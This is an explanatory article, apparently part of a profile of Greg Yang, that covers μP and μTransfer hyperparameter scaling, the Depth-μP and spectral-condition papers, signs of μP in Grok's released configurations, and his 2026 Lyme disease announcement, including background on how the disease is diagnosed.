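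Developers had already found part of the rule by trial and error. In a September 2024 guide written with the chipmaker Cerebras, the research group EleutherAI plotted learning rates against model width for five well-known families of language models, including GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA. The rates fell roughly as $1/n$, though the largest models departed a little from the trend. The theory explains this pattern and specifies which weights should not follow it.

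### From width 256 to width 4,096

Suppose a developer has tuned a transformer of width 256, with four attention heads of 64 numbers each, and found that the best learning rate is 0.001. The developer now wants a transformer of width 4,096, which is 16 times as wide. The two parametrizations are identical at width 256. In the table below, "initial size" means the standard deviation of the random initial weights. The figures for the small model are invented.

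| Setting | Width 256 | Width 4,096, μP | Width 4,096, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, initial size | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Hidden weights, initial size | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| Output weights, initial size | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 |
| Output multiplier | 1 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| Learning rate, embeddings and biases | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate, hidden weights | 0.001 | 0.0000625 | 0.001 |
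| Learning rate, output weights | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Attention multiplier, 64 heads of 64 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Attention multiplier, 4 heads of 1,024 | 1/8 | 1/128 | 1/32 |

The last two rows are alternatives, since the developer can widen the attention layers by adding heads or by enlarging each head. The figures for hidden matrices are for those with 256 inputs in the small model. In the usual design, one feed-forward matrix has four times as many inputs, so its initial weights are half as large at both widths, but its learning rate falls by the same factor of 16.

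With these settings, a step at width 4,096 shifts a hidden unit's total by about $0.0000625\times 4{,}096$, or 0.26, the same as at width 256. The output weights also have the same effect as before, because the multiplier of 1/16 offsets the sixteenfold increase in the number of features. The developer copies everything else unchanged, including the schedule for lowering the learning rate. The free software package, mup, makes these changes automatically by comparing the shapes of the small and large models.

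### Which settings carry over

μTransfer means tuning a narrow μP model and copying its best settings to the large one, which the developer then trains once. One round of tuning can serve a whole family of models of different sizes.

*Tensor Programs V* uses a simple sum to explain why the best hyperparameters should stay the same as a network widens. Suppose a developer wants $c$ times the sum of $n$ random numbers of size 1 to have a typical size of 3. The best $c$ is $3/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.19 at $n=256$ and 0.047 at $n=4{,}096$. If the developer writes $c=\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ and tunes $\alpha$ instead, the best $\alpha$ is 3 in both cases. μP rescales all the relevant hyperparameters of a network together in this way. Since a μP network approaches a definite limit as it widens, its loss as a function of the hyperparameters should approach a fixed curve with a fixed minimum.

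The paper also argues that no other abc-parametrization can do this. In the kernel regime the features do not change, so the limit is little help in tuning a network that depends on them. Other rules that allow feature learning leave some weights stuck at their initial values in the limit, so the learning rates for those weights have no effect there, though they do in any real network. Microsoft supported this argument with a CIFAR-10 experiment in which researchers widened a simple network from 256 to 8,192 units using many rules between the standard one and μP. Only μP kept the best learning rate stable as the network widened.

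The settings that transfer include the learning rate and its schedule, momentum and Adam's averaging constants, the scale of the initial weights, and fixed multipliers in particular layers. Settings for regularization, which keeps a network from memorizing its training data, do not transfer well. Examples include dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. The right amount of regularization depends on the amount of data as well as the model's size, and μP does not account for the data. This matters little in pretraining, where data is plentiful, but it limits the method's use for fine-tuning a pretrained model on a small dataset.

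The theory covers only changes in width, but the researchers also tried transferring settings across depth, batch size (the number of examples in each step), text length and number of training steps. Transfer generally worked for transformers if the small model had a width of at least about 256, four layers, a batch size of 32, texts of 128 tokens and 5,000 training steps. Transfer across depth was the least reliable. The best scale for the initial weights changed with the number of layers, and transfer failed in transformers that normalize activations after each block instead of before it. *Don't be lazy* (2025) introduced a parametrization that also transfers settings across depth.

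Very small attention heads made the small model's results noisy, which can mislead developers, so the researchers advise keeping each head at about 32 numbers or more while shrinking everything else. They also recommend starting the output weights and the attention queries at zero. Otherwise the small model starts with random outputs and attention scores that would be almost absent from the large one, and these can change which settings look best.

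Transferring settings from a large model to a small one helps with debugging. When a transformer of width 8,192 diverged partway through training, the researchers copied its settings to one of width 256 and reproduced the failure with little compute. They found that its attention scores were growing far too large, and later confirmed the same cause in the large model. In a separate project, a language model with 6 billion parameters kept becoming unstable. They reproduced the instability in a model with 100 million parameters, and retuning the small model solved the problem.

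### Testing an implementation

A developer can easily apply μP to most of a network and miss one layer. The paper therefore recommends a coordinate check, in which the developer trains the network for a few steps at several widths and plots the average size of the numbers in each layer against width. If the implementation is right, the lines are flat after a few steps. A line that keeps rising or falling toward zero points to the faulty layer. The software's page advises using a higher learning rate than in real training, to make errors easier to see.

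EleutherAI's guide applies the check to a small two-layer version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, trained for ten steps at several widths, and adds the changes one at a time. At first, the initial hidden weights did not shrink with width, and the activations grew in proportion to width. Correcting those weights made the hidden activations stable at the start, but they still grew with width after each update. Lowering the hidden learning rate fixed this, but the output scores still grew. Dividing the output by the square root of the width ratio kept the scores stable only at the start, while dividing by the ratio itself kept them stable after the updates too.

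The new attention scaling made almost no difference in this test, because queries and keys become correlated only later in training. A developer who forgot that change could therefore pass a ten-step check. A longer test compares whole training curves, since under μP a wider model should do at least as well as a narrower one throughout. *Tensor Programs V* confirmed this with a four-layer GPT-3-style transformer at widths from 256 to 32,768, except for a brief stretch early in training. The paper attributes that exception to noise, because the computing budget allowed only one run at each width.

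### Translation and BERT

After small experiments showed that the best settings stayed the same as models grew, the researchers tested whether μTransfer beat ordinary tuning with the same computing power. They started with a 40-million-parameter transformer that translates German into English. For μTransfer, they tuned a version a quarter as wide, with 4 million parameters. The same computing power let them try 5 random combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on the small one. They repeated the search 25 times for each method and trained every winning combination from five random starts.

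μTransfer had a median score of 35.33 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations, compared with 35.00 for direct tuning. The gap was wider among unlucky searches. A quarter of the direct searches scored 33.62 or less, compared with 35.27 or less for μTransfer. The translation software's default settings, which developers had probably tuned heavily, reached 35.40. μTransfer therefore made a good result much more dependable but hardly improved on the best known one. Its advantage came from trials that needed less computation, since direct tuning did slightly better when both methods tried the same number of combinations.

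The result was similar for a larger English-to-German translation model with 211 million parameters, which the researchers tuned using a 15-million-parameter version. Over three repeated searches, μTransfer had a median score of 26.34 and a best score of 26.42, compared with 26.40 for the default settings. Each search that tuned the large model directly had enough compute to try only three combinations of settings. The best of these searches scored 25.69, and the median search produced a model that diverged.

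BERT was a harder test because the small model also had fewer layers than the largest target. Google introduced BERT in 2018 as a language model that learns by filling in missing words. The researchers tuned a model with 13 million parameters, ten layers and a width of 256, and used the result for both BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, and BERT-large, with 350 million. They tried 256 combinations of six hyperparameters for 100,000 steps each, a tenth of the length of a full run. Each trial cost about 1/220 as much as pretraining BERT-large, so the whole search cost slightly more than one such run. They compared the results with a well-tuned version of BERT from the chipmaker Nvidia:

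| Model and settings | Test loss | MNLI accuracy | QQP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, Nvidia's settings | 1.995 | 84.2% / 84.2% | 90.6% |
| BERT-base, μTransfer | 1.970 | 84.3% / 84.8% | 90.8% |
| BERT-large, Nvidia's settings | 1.731 | 86.3% / 86.2% | 90.9% |
| BERT-large, μTransfer | 1.683 | 87.0% / 86.5% | 91.4% |

MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and it has two test sets. QQP tests whether a model can tell if two questions mean the same thing. The gains are small but consistent, and they are larger for the larger model, as we would expect if larger models had been tuned less well.

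In all these language experiments, training with the standard parametrization diverged when the researchers copied the small model's settings. This comparison somewhat overstates μP's advantage, because an experienced developer would have lowered the learning rate for a model 27 times as large. The difference was much smaller for image recognition. The researchers tuned a network at an eighth of its final width and tested the full version on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It classified 77.16 percent of them correctly with μP and 76.75 percent with the standard parametrization.

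Most of the small experiments also used unusual training conditions, with a constant learning rate and many passes over a small dataset. In *u-μP* (2024), Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues found that transfer weakened under conditions more typical of language model training and recovered after two changes to the setup.

### GPT-3

In the GPT-3 experiment, the 40-million-parameter model had the same 32 layers as the 6.7-billion-parameter one, but a width of 256 instead of 4,096. The researchers ran 467 trials with random settings, training the small model on 4 billion tokens in 350 of them and on 16 billion in the other 117. About a fifth of the shorter runs and a third of the longer ones diverged. Similar settings worked best at both lengths, so the researchers could tune on far less text than the 300 billion tokens planned for the large model.

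The cost of training a transformer is roughly proportional to its parameters times its training tokens, so the cost of tuning relative to the final run was

$$\frac{40\text{ million}\times(350\times 4\text{ billion}+117\times 16\text{ billion})}{6.7\text{ billion}\times 300\text{ billion}}\approx 0.065.$$

The paper rounds this to 7 percent. The learning rate and the scale of the initial weights mattered most. Of the other four hyperparameters, the researchers changed only the embedding multiplier, which they raised from 1 to 10.

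Yang and his coauthors compared the resulting model with the original GPT-3 of the same size, a new model trained with the original hyperparameters, and a GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a passage, and LAMBADA tests whether it can predict a passage's last word.

| Test | 6.7B, μTransfer | 6.7B, new run | 6.7B, original | 13B, original |
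|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.98 | 2.03 | – | – |
| HellaSwag, no worked examples | 72.0% | 66.7% | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| LAMBADA, no worked examples | 73.5% | 70.8% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, several worked examples | 74.7% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 81.3% |

The μTransfer model beat the other two models of its size on most tests and did about as well as the one twice as large. An exception was LAMBADA with several worked examples, where it came last.

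These comparisons do not isolate the effect of μTransfer, because the models differed in other ways. The μTransfer model used relative attention, which accounts for the distance between tokens, while the original GPT-3 models used absolute positions. The researchers had meant to use relative attention in their new comparison run too, but found after the experiments that they had used absolute attention by mistake. The 2022 version of the paper reports this mistake, but the main text of the 2021 conference version does not. The μTransfer model also kept diverging with 16-bit numbers because some of its gradients were too small to represent, so the researchers switched it to 32-bit numbers and left the comparison run at 16. An abstract on the Broad Institute's website, for a talk by Microsoft's Deep Learning Group, says that the model matched the larger GPT-3 "with some asterisks".

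The experiment shows that settings tuned on a model 168 times smaller can produce a strong model with billions of parameters, and that the tuning takes a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better hyperparameters. The smaller translation experiment is better evidence on that point because it compared two ways of tuning the same model on equal budgets and repeated each many times.

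### Why a small model is enough

μTransfer is useful only because, as a network gets wider, its best settings converge much sooner than its loss does. The small network has to be wide enough for its best settings to match those of the large one, but if that width also made it perform as well, nobody would need to train the large one. In the GPT-3 experiment, a width of 256 was enough to find a good learning rate but far too small for a good language model. *Tensor Programs V* leaves the question of why the settings converge sooner to future research.

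The existence of an infinite-width limit suggests that the best settings and the loss both converge, but it does not explain why the settings converge faster. The paper compares the best settings to a coarse property of the network and its exact behaviour to a fine detail, which describes the difference but does not explain it.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) later defined transfer as fast if the loss from using slightly wrong settings shrinks faster with width than the remaining benefit of making the network wider. It gives simple examples where this happens and where it does not. According to *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026), Hayou (2026) proved that the best learning rate converges under μP in deep networks without nonlinearities, but convergence alone does not guarantee fast transfer.

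## 2023 to 2025: what Yang did at xAI

When xAI launched in July 2023, Yang wrote in a post quoted by Digital Trends that a "theory of everything" for large neural networks would be central to taking AI "to the next level", and that AI would in turn help everyone understand the mathematical universe. He called his research direction at xAI "Math for AI" and "AI for Math", according to Longport's *Musk xAI's first research findings are released!* (2023), an article translated from the Chinese outlet Quantum Bit.

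The "theory of everything" is better read as Yang's own research program than as a plan for xAI. His post was about what AI needed in general, and at the company's launch event on 14 July, Musk described its purpose as building artificial general intelligence in order to understand the universe. *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023) reported that Yang used the event to compare the state of AI with the invention of quantum physics and general relativity. Some reporters did take the post as a company plan, and SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk is leading a new AI startup* (2023) reported that xAI would focus on the mathematics of deep learning.

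The abstract for his talk that September, in the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Special Semester* (2023), introduces what Yang called the Optimal Scaling Thesis, which connects the infinite limit of any kind of "size" with the best design for a large model. Work on μP had shown this for width. Depth was the obvious next case, and he published a paper on it a month later.

### Scaling a network's depth

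Adding layers to a network beyond the first few dozen used to make even the training error worse. Residual networks, which include transformers, partly solved this by having each block of layers add its output to its input instead of replacing it. The remaining problem is that these additions accumulate. If each of 64 blocks adds an independent random contribution of size 1, the total is about $\sqrt{64}$, or 8, and it grows with depth.

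Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Programs VI*, proposed a rule they called Depth-μP. In a network with $L$ blocks, it multiplies each block's output by a constant over $\sqrt{L}$:

$$x^{l}=x^{l-1}+\frac{a}{\sqrt{L}}\,g^{l}(x^{l-1};W^{l}).$$

Here $x^{l-1}$ is the input to block $l$, $g^l$ is what the block computes with its weights $W^l$, and $a$ is a hyperparameter tuned on a shallower network. With 64 blocks and $a=1$, each contribution is now about 1/8, and together they come to about 1.

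That handles initialization, but training needs a second correction. The changes that a training step makes in different blocks push the output in similar directions, so they add up in proportion to $L$ rather than $\sqrt{L}$. Each block's change should therefore contribute only 1/64. The multiplier supplies a factor of 1/8, and smaller weight changes must supply the other 1/8. Under Adam, the developer divides the learning rate by $\sqrt{L}$. Under plain gradient descent, the learning rate can stay the same because the multiplier has already made the gradients smaller.

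To find out whether another rule would do as well, the researchers considered every combination of a multiplier proportional to $L^{-\alpha}$ and a weight change proportional to $L^{-\gamma}$, first letting the width grow without bound and then the depth. For blocks with one layer, the combinations behave as follows:

| Exponents | As the network gets deeper |
|---|---|
| $\alpha<1/2$ | Activations blow up at initialization |
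| $\alpha+\gamma<1$ | Activations or outputs blow up in training |
| $\alpha+\gamma>1$ | Training stops having any effect |
| $\alpha+\gamma=1$, $\alpha>1$ | Activations blow up in training |
| $\alpha+\gamma=1$, $1/2<\alpha\le 1$ | Features change, but nearby layers become almost the same |
| $\alpha=\gamma=1/2$ (Depth-μP) | Features change, and nearby layers stay different |

The last two rows differ in what Yang and colleagues call feature diversity. Under Depth-μP, the features change from layer to layer somewhat like a random walk, so two layers separated by 1 percent of the network's depth differ by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 0.1. With a multiplier of $1/L$, the features follow a smooth curve and the difference is proportional to 0.01, so most layers in a very deep network do nearly the same thing as their neighbours.

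The researchers trained networks with up to 1,024 one-layer blocks on CIFAR-10. Under Depth-μP, the best learning rate drifted a little in shallow networks but stayed near 0.001 from 64 blocks onward, and deeper networks reached a lower loss. In the standard parametrization, the best rate moved a lot, and very deep networks did worse even at their own best rate. The best rate also moved under the $1/L$ rule, which allows feature learning, so feature learning alone isn't enough for hyperparameters to transfer. The theory also predicted that the absolute value would preserve more diversity than other nonlinearities of its type, and networks that used it performed significantly better.

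### Why the depth rule does not settle transformers

The result is much weaker for transformers, because their attention and feed-forward blocks each have more than one layer of weights. The simplest such block multiplies its input by $W_1$ and then by $W_2$. After training changes these by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the block computes

$$(W_2+\Delta_2)(W_1+\Delta_1)x=W_2W_1x+\Delta_2W_1x+W_2\Delta_1x+\Delta_2\Delta_1x.$$

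With 64 blocks, each change is about 1/8 as strong as the initial weights. After the multiplier, the two middle terms contribute about 1/64 per block, or about 1 over the whole network. The last term, the only one that combines the two layers' changes, contributes at most 1/512 per block, or 1/8 in total. With 1,024 blocks, its total is at most 1/32. Because this term approaches zero as depth grows, each layer in a very deep network learns as though the other were frozen.

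Experiments with two-layer blocks showed the effect. In a network of two blocks, doubling the learning rate had about the same effect as quadrupling the multiplier. With 1,024 blocks, it was equivalent to only doubling the multiplier. A scaling rule can shift the best values of the two settings but can't change how they trade off against each other, so no rule for these two settings can transfer them reliably. Yang and his coauthors showed that giving each layer in the block its own learning rate doesn't help either, because making the changes large enough to interact would either destabilize the network or destroy its feature diversity. They concluded that their analysis was missing some important hyperparameter and left finding it to future work.

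They also trained transformers of different depths on about 4 billion tokens of web text. At the end of training, the best learning rate fell with depth roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, as the rule predicts, but halfway through it was about the same at every depth. A rule whose accuracy depends on when training stops is risky for an expensive run, and the paper calls it "likely to be brittle". The paper recommends measuring how the best learning rate changes with depth and extending the trend, which is the trial and error that μP had made unnecessary for width.

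In a livestream about the paper, someone asked Yang how the work differed from OpenAI's technology. He replied that it was not yet directly related to practical applications, according to Longport. The experiments support his answer, because in October 2023 xAI still could not derive a dependable rule for making a transformer deeper from the theory. Other researchers have since worked on the problem.

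Longport called the paper xAI's first public research result, but Yang was the only author from the company. His co-authors were Dingli Yu at Princeton, Chen Zhu at Nvidia and Soufiane Hayou at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Some of the work dates from Yu's internship at Microsoft. Yang developed the core theory and ran most of the experiments in the final version, and Zhu ran the transformer tests.

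### The spectral condition

Yang's other paper that month went back to width and made μP much easier to derive. In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) wrote that people in the field did not understand μP's principles well, and they replaced the Tensor Programs argument with fairly elementary linear algebra. Their derivation starts from the spectral norm of a matrix, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector.

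Suppose a layer receives 256 numbers and produces 1,024, and all of them should be about 1 in size. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the input has length 16 and the output should have length 32. The matrix therefore needs to stretch its input by a factor of 2. For a layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, the condition is

$$\|W\|_*\sim\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|\Delta W\|_*\sim\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}},$$

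where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the spectral norm, $\Delta W$ is the change in one training step, and $\sim$ means that the two sides grow in the same proportion as the network widens. The first part keeps the features at a steady size, and the second makes them change by a noticeable amount at each step.

A spectral norm is an upper limit on stretching, and an ordinary vector might be stretched far less. The argument therefore depends on showing that layers come close to the limit. A random matrix does so, up to a constant factor, if it has at least as many outputs as inputs. A training step on one example changes the weights by $\Delta W=-\eta\,g\,x^\top$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $g$ is the gradient at its output. A matrix of this form stretches vectors along $x$ the most, so the change has its full effect on that same input.

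This explains an old puzzle about wide networks, in which each weight barely changes during training. In a square matrix of width 4,096, the initial weights are about 1/64 in size and a well-scaled change is about 1/4,096. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is 64 for the initial matrix and 1 for the change. But their spectral norms are comparable, because the small changes all act in one direction while the random weights are spread over thousands of directions. Some earlier training methods kept the Frobenius norm of each update proportional to that of the weights, which makes the updates too large in a wide network.

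The rules of μP follow in a few lines. A random matrix whose entries have standard deviation $\sigma$ has a spectral norm of about $\sigma(\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}+\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}})$. Setting this equal to $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}}$ gives

$$\sigma\sim\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}}\min\left\{1,\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}\right\}.$$

This initialization scale is $1/\sqrt n$ for a hidden matrix with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, and $1/n$ for an output layer with $n$ inputs and a fixed number of outputs. The smaller output initialization distinguishes μP from the standard parametrization.

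For plain gradient descent, suppose that a step should change the loss by an amount that does not depend on width. The change in the loss is roughly the size of the weight change times the size of the gradient, so the gradient must have a spectral norm of about $\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}/n_{\text{out}}}$. A weight change of the right size then requires a learning rate of $n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}$. Adam's first step on a single example moves every weight by $\eta$, which gives a change with spectral norm $\eta\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}n_{\text{out}}}$, so the condition requires $\eta\sim 1/n_{\text{in}}$. These are the same rates as before, but one formula now covers every layer, including layers of unequal width.

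The derivation assumes that the changes do not cancel the existing weights and that the batch size does not grow with width. Yang and colleagues also tested large batches, where many examples each pull the weights in their own direction and could disrupt the alignment. In small networks of width 300, the updates still had an effective rank below 10, out of a possible 300, so they acted in only a few directions. The researchers did not test large language models.

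The paper let researchers outside xAI work out scaling rules without learning Tensor Programs, which made the field less dependent on Yang. It probably did more to spread the use of μP elsewhere than to help any particular model at xAI. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) later made the spectral condition the definition of feature learning, and the optimizer Muon also controls the spectral norm of each update.

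### Traces of μP in Grok

xAI released the weights of Grok-1 on 17 March 2024, together with code for running it, according to the University of Kentucky's *grok architecture*. It later released the weights of Grok 2, which it had trained and used in 2024, according to the model card, xAI's *Grok 2*. Both models contain fixed multipliers of the kind that μP uses. For Grok-1, the values appear in a configuration on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and in vLLM, a program for running them. Hugging Face also hosts a copy of Grok 2's configuration.

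| | Grok-1 | Grok 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 6,144 | 8,192 |
| Embedding multiplier | $78.38=\sqrt{6144}$ | $90.51=\sqrt{8192}$ |
| Output multiplier | $0.577=\sqrt{2048/6144}$ | $0.5=\sqrt{2048/8192}$ |
| Output multiplier divided by embedding multiplier | 0.00737 | 0.00552 |

The embedding multiplier is poor evidence by itself, because the original transformer of 2017 also multiplied its embeddings by the square root of the width. Grok-1's attention multiplier, 0.0884, doesn't help either, because it equals $1/\sqrt{128}$, the conventional factor for attention scores when each head handles 128 numbers, as Grok-1's do. μP would require a different factor only if the heads got larger, and Grok 2's heads are the same size. The vLLM code applies the multiplier to the attention layer's output instead of the scores, so the code may not reflect how xAI used the multiplier in training.

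The output multiplier is more revealing. The usual design has none, and in the usual form of μP it falls as $1/n$. In Grok it falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, which is compatible with μP because Grok-1 uses one table of weights for both its embeddings and its output layer. Under Adam, a developer can increase both multipliers by a factor of $\sqrt n$ and offset the change by shrinking the table's initial weights and learning rate by the same factor. μP's values of 1 for the embeddings and $1/n$ for the output are therefore equivalent to Grok's $\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$ with this adjustment.

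This rewriting doesn't change the ratio between the two multipliers, so that ratio can be compared across the models. Grok 2's ratio is 0.75 times Grok-1's, and Grok-1's width is 0.75 times Grok 2's (6,144 against 8,192). The ratio therefore falls exactly as $1/n$, as μP requires if Grok 2 shares its table in the same way as Grok-1. Both output multipliers would equal 1 at a width of 2,048, which suggests that xAI used 2,048 as its base width, the width at which μP and the standard parametrization agree. The models xAI tuned may have had a different width.

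The evidence comes from only two models, and a developer could add an output multiplier just to keep the initial scores small. More seriously, the configurations are for running a finished model and omit the learning rates used in training. A company could copy the multipliers without lowering the learning rate for hidden weights, as μP requires. Blake and colleagues were rightly cautious in writing that Grok's multipliers "suggest the use of µP".

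Yang, who had firsthand knowledge from working at xAI, said in November 2023 that Grok depended on hyperparameter transfer, which makes the case much stronger. His statement and the multipliers together make it very likely that xAI used some form of μP for Grok-1, and the same pattern in Grok 2 suggests that the company kept it. None of this evidence covers Grok 3 or Grok 4. xAI was not necessarily ahead of its rivals in this respect, since Longport reported that Yang had said OpenAI used μTransfer for GPT-4. Blake and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report lists *Tensor Programs V* among its references without citing it in the text.

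Using μP in Grok probably took more than copying a table of scaling rules. The language models in *Tensor Programs V* were ordinary transformers, whereas Grok-1 is a mixture of experts, in which a small component called a router sends each token through two of eight feed-forward networks, the experts. Somebody at xAI had to decide how to scale the router and the experts. Yang was the obvious person to ask, but the released files do not show who did the work.

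### Yang's share of the work

People often describe Yang's work at xAI as "deep learning theory and mathematical modeling". The two papers and his talks support the "deep learning theory" part. It is less clear what "mathematical modeling" refers to, because the term usually means describing an outside system, such as an epidemic or a market, and the papers are about neural networks themselves. The description also omits the practical work of tuning and scaling Grok, where his knowledge would have been most valuable to the company.

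Little of that practical work is publicly documented, especially after 2023. His papers and talks show what he knew, but not how he divided his time or which decisions about Grok he made. They contain no results from "AI for Math", the other half of the research direction he had announced.

Other people also led major parts of Grok's training, so Yang should not be credited with all of it. Press reports in 2026 named Manuel Kroiss as the leader of xAI's pretraining team and Tony Wu as the leader of its reasoning team, which worked on step-by-step problem solving. μTransfer saves the most money in pretraining, so Kroiss's team would have needed to know how to use it whether or not Yang was there. Igor Babuschkin, the other xAI co-founder who worked on *Tensor Programs V*, left in 2025, according to Business Insider.

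## The announcement of 20 January 2026 and the first reports

Yang announced his illness on a Tuesday in a post on X. Business Insider gave the fullest account of what he wrote.

Yang fell ill in early 2025. He believed he had recovered, but weeks later he was still tired and noticed that he was less creative than before. The symptoms got worse. A workout or certain foods could leave him exhausted for days, and during one week he slept 12 hours a day and still did not recover. After several rounds of tests, his doctor diagnosed Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that people usually catch from ticks. The diagnosis surprised Yang, who did not recall a tick bite.

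Yang thought he had probably contracted the infection long before, but that the symptoms had become noticeable only after he "pushed [himself] hard building xAI and weakened [his] immune system". He felt lucky to have discovered it relatively early, presumably meaning soon after the symptoms appeared.

Yang wrote that he would move into an informal advisory role immediately and "go founder mode on my health". Founder mode is start-up slang for a founder running a company hands-on instead of delegating. He wanted to fix the problem so that he could push himself "even harder when I rebound". Musk replied that he hoped Yang would "get well soon" and added, "Maybe Grok will find a cure!"

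### Leaving, stepping down or stepping back

The first reports differed on whether Yang had left. Business Insider wrote that he was "stepping back" and "shifting into an advisory role". Bloomberg Law wrote the same day that he was "stepping down from the company" and would be an informal adviser, under a headline with the words "Leaves Musk's Startup".

News reports mostly stopped mentioning Yang's adviser role in February, when two more co-founders left and reporters began to count how many remained. Fortune wrote that Yang had "departed last month". Futurism wrote that he had "decided to step back from his role", but a few lines later included him in the half of the founding team that had "resigned". After the last of the other founders left, Gizmodo's *Ahead of the SpaceX IPO, xAI Has Now Shed All 11* counted Yang among those who no longer worked for the company.

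Most of these descriptions are defensible. Yang gave up his job, so he belongs in a count of founders who no longer worked at xAI. But "resigned" and "leaves" suggest a more complete departure than he described, and readers who saw only the later counts could easily assume he had quit over a disagreement or gone to a competitor. He gave his health as the reason, and in January he announced no other job.

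Little is known about the advisory role except that it was described as informal and began at once. Business Insider reported no duties, hours, pay or end date, and didn't say whether Yang would still have access to xAI's code and training results. That access matters a good deal to how much the company lost, because an adviser who can look at a failing training run can help far more than one who answers an occasional general question.

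Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive who gave up her full-time job in July 2026 because of illness, remained active as an adviser. She told Fortune (2026) in August that she was still in a Slack messaging channel with OpenAI's leaders. She also spoke regularly with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, who had taken over most of her responsibilities. Yang's role could have been as active as Simo's or little more than a courtesy.

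### How doctors diagnose Lyme disease

A spreading rash often helps doctors recognize Lyme disease early, but some patients never get one or do not notice it. Doctors then rely more on blood tests, which are easy to misread. The tests detect antibodies, the proteins that the body makes against the bacterium, and not the bacterium itself, as the physician Jake Scott explains in *The wrong cure*, an opinion article for the University of Minnesota infectious disease center CIDRAP.

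IgM antibodies appear in the first days and weeks of an infection and then fade, while IgG antibodies build up a little later and last for years. A patient who has been ill with Lyme disease for a long time should therefore have plenty of IgG, and a test that finds only IgM is probably a false alarm. Scott cites guidelines in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tells doctors to disregard an IgM result once a patient has been ill for more than 30 days.

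IgG results can mislead too. One common test, the Western blot, checks for antibodies against several Lyme proteins and shows each match as a band on a strip. The federal criteria require at least five of ten IgG bands for a positive result, because some of these proteins closely resemble those of harmless bacteria in the mouth and gut. In one study that Scott cites, nearly half of healthy people had the most common band. A patient with two bands may think the result partly confirms Lyme disease, but it is negative by the standard criteria.

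The patient's history may not settle the diagnosis, because fatigue, aching joints and poor concentration have many possible causes. Someone who tests positive years after a tick bite may have had Lyme disease in the past and now have a different illness. Business Insider did not report which tests Yang had or what they showed, so these rules can't be used to confirm or doubt his diagnosis.

Neither Business Insider nor Bloomberg Law called Yang's illness "chronic Lyme". Doctors widely accept that some people stay tired or in pain after antibiotics have treated the infection. The disputed claim is that the bacteria commonly survive treatment and go on causing illness for years. This dispute returned to the news in late May 2026, when the US health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced a plan to combat Lyme disease. Cara (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s New Lyme Plan Is More Conspiracy Than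 Science*, welcomed the plan's extra research money. But he wrote that parts of the plan rested on an unsupported belief that Lyme routinely causes chronic infections which ordinary antibiotics cannot cure and most doctors ignore. Adam Gaffney, a critical care doctor whom Cara quoted, called the plan a "love letter to medical pseudoscience".

Scott wrote that most patients who come to him looking for an answer already have a diagnosis, usually chronic Lyme, and that it is usually wrong. These patients had already seen many doctors without success, so his experience, though useful, does not show how often the diagnosis is wrong in general. He took their suffering seriously, but complained that a mistaken label can bring great relief to someone who has spent years looking for an explanation.

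Yang's post also drew medical advice from non-doctors. Tim Ferriss, an author and podcaster who has had Lyme disease twice, began a reply to him on X and expanded it into an article on tim.blog. He recommended one or two months on a strict ketogenic diet, with less than 20 grams of carbohydrate a day, during or after a course of antibiotics. Ferriss reasoned that the Lyme bacterium depends largely on carbohydrates for energy, though he acknowledged that it can use other fuels. He reported that the diet had worked for him and four friends. This is very weak evidence, because it covers only five people with no comparison group, Ferriss had already taken antibiotics, and people sometimes improve with time. Ferriss said that he was not a doctor and that he considered antibiotics critical.

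Six months after the announcement, journalists who mentioned Yang's health still relied on his January post. The Next Web's July article *She left the AI race over her health* repeated his remark about founder mode and did not report whether he had recovered.

### Claims about xAI's models

Some early reports said that the effect of Yang's departure on xAI's roadmap was still being assessed and that the company aimed to release Grok 5 in January 2026. This was reasonable to write on the day, but it is no evidence either way about whether the models would get worse. Business Insider's article contained no assessment of the effect on Grok, from an insider or anyone else.

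Grok 5's January target date made the news sound more urgent than it probably was. Developers choose the main settings before pretraining begins, so if xAI really expected to release the model that month, it must have made most of the decisions that depended on Yang's expertise well before the 20th. Losing him would matter more for the next model, or for Grok 5 if xAI had to redesign and retrain it.

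Yang's illness may have limited his work at xAI long before anyone outside the company knew about it, so 20 January may not be when the company lost his full attention. By his own account, he had less energy and creativity from early 2025 onward, and xAI released Grok 4 that July. In his post, as Business Insider reported it, he did not say how much he had continued to work.

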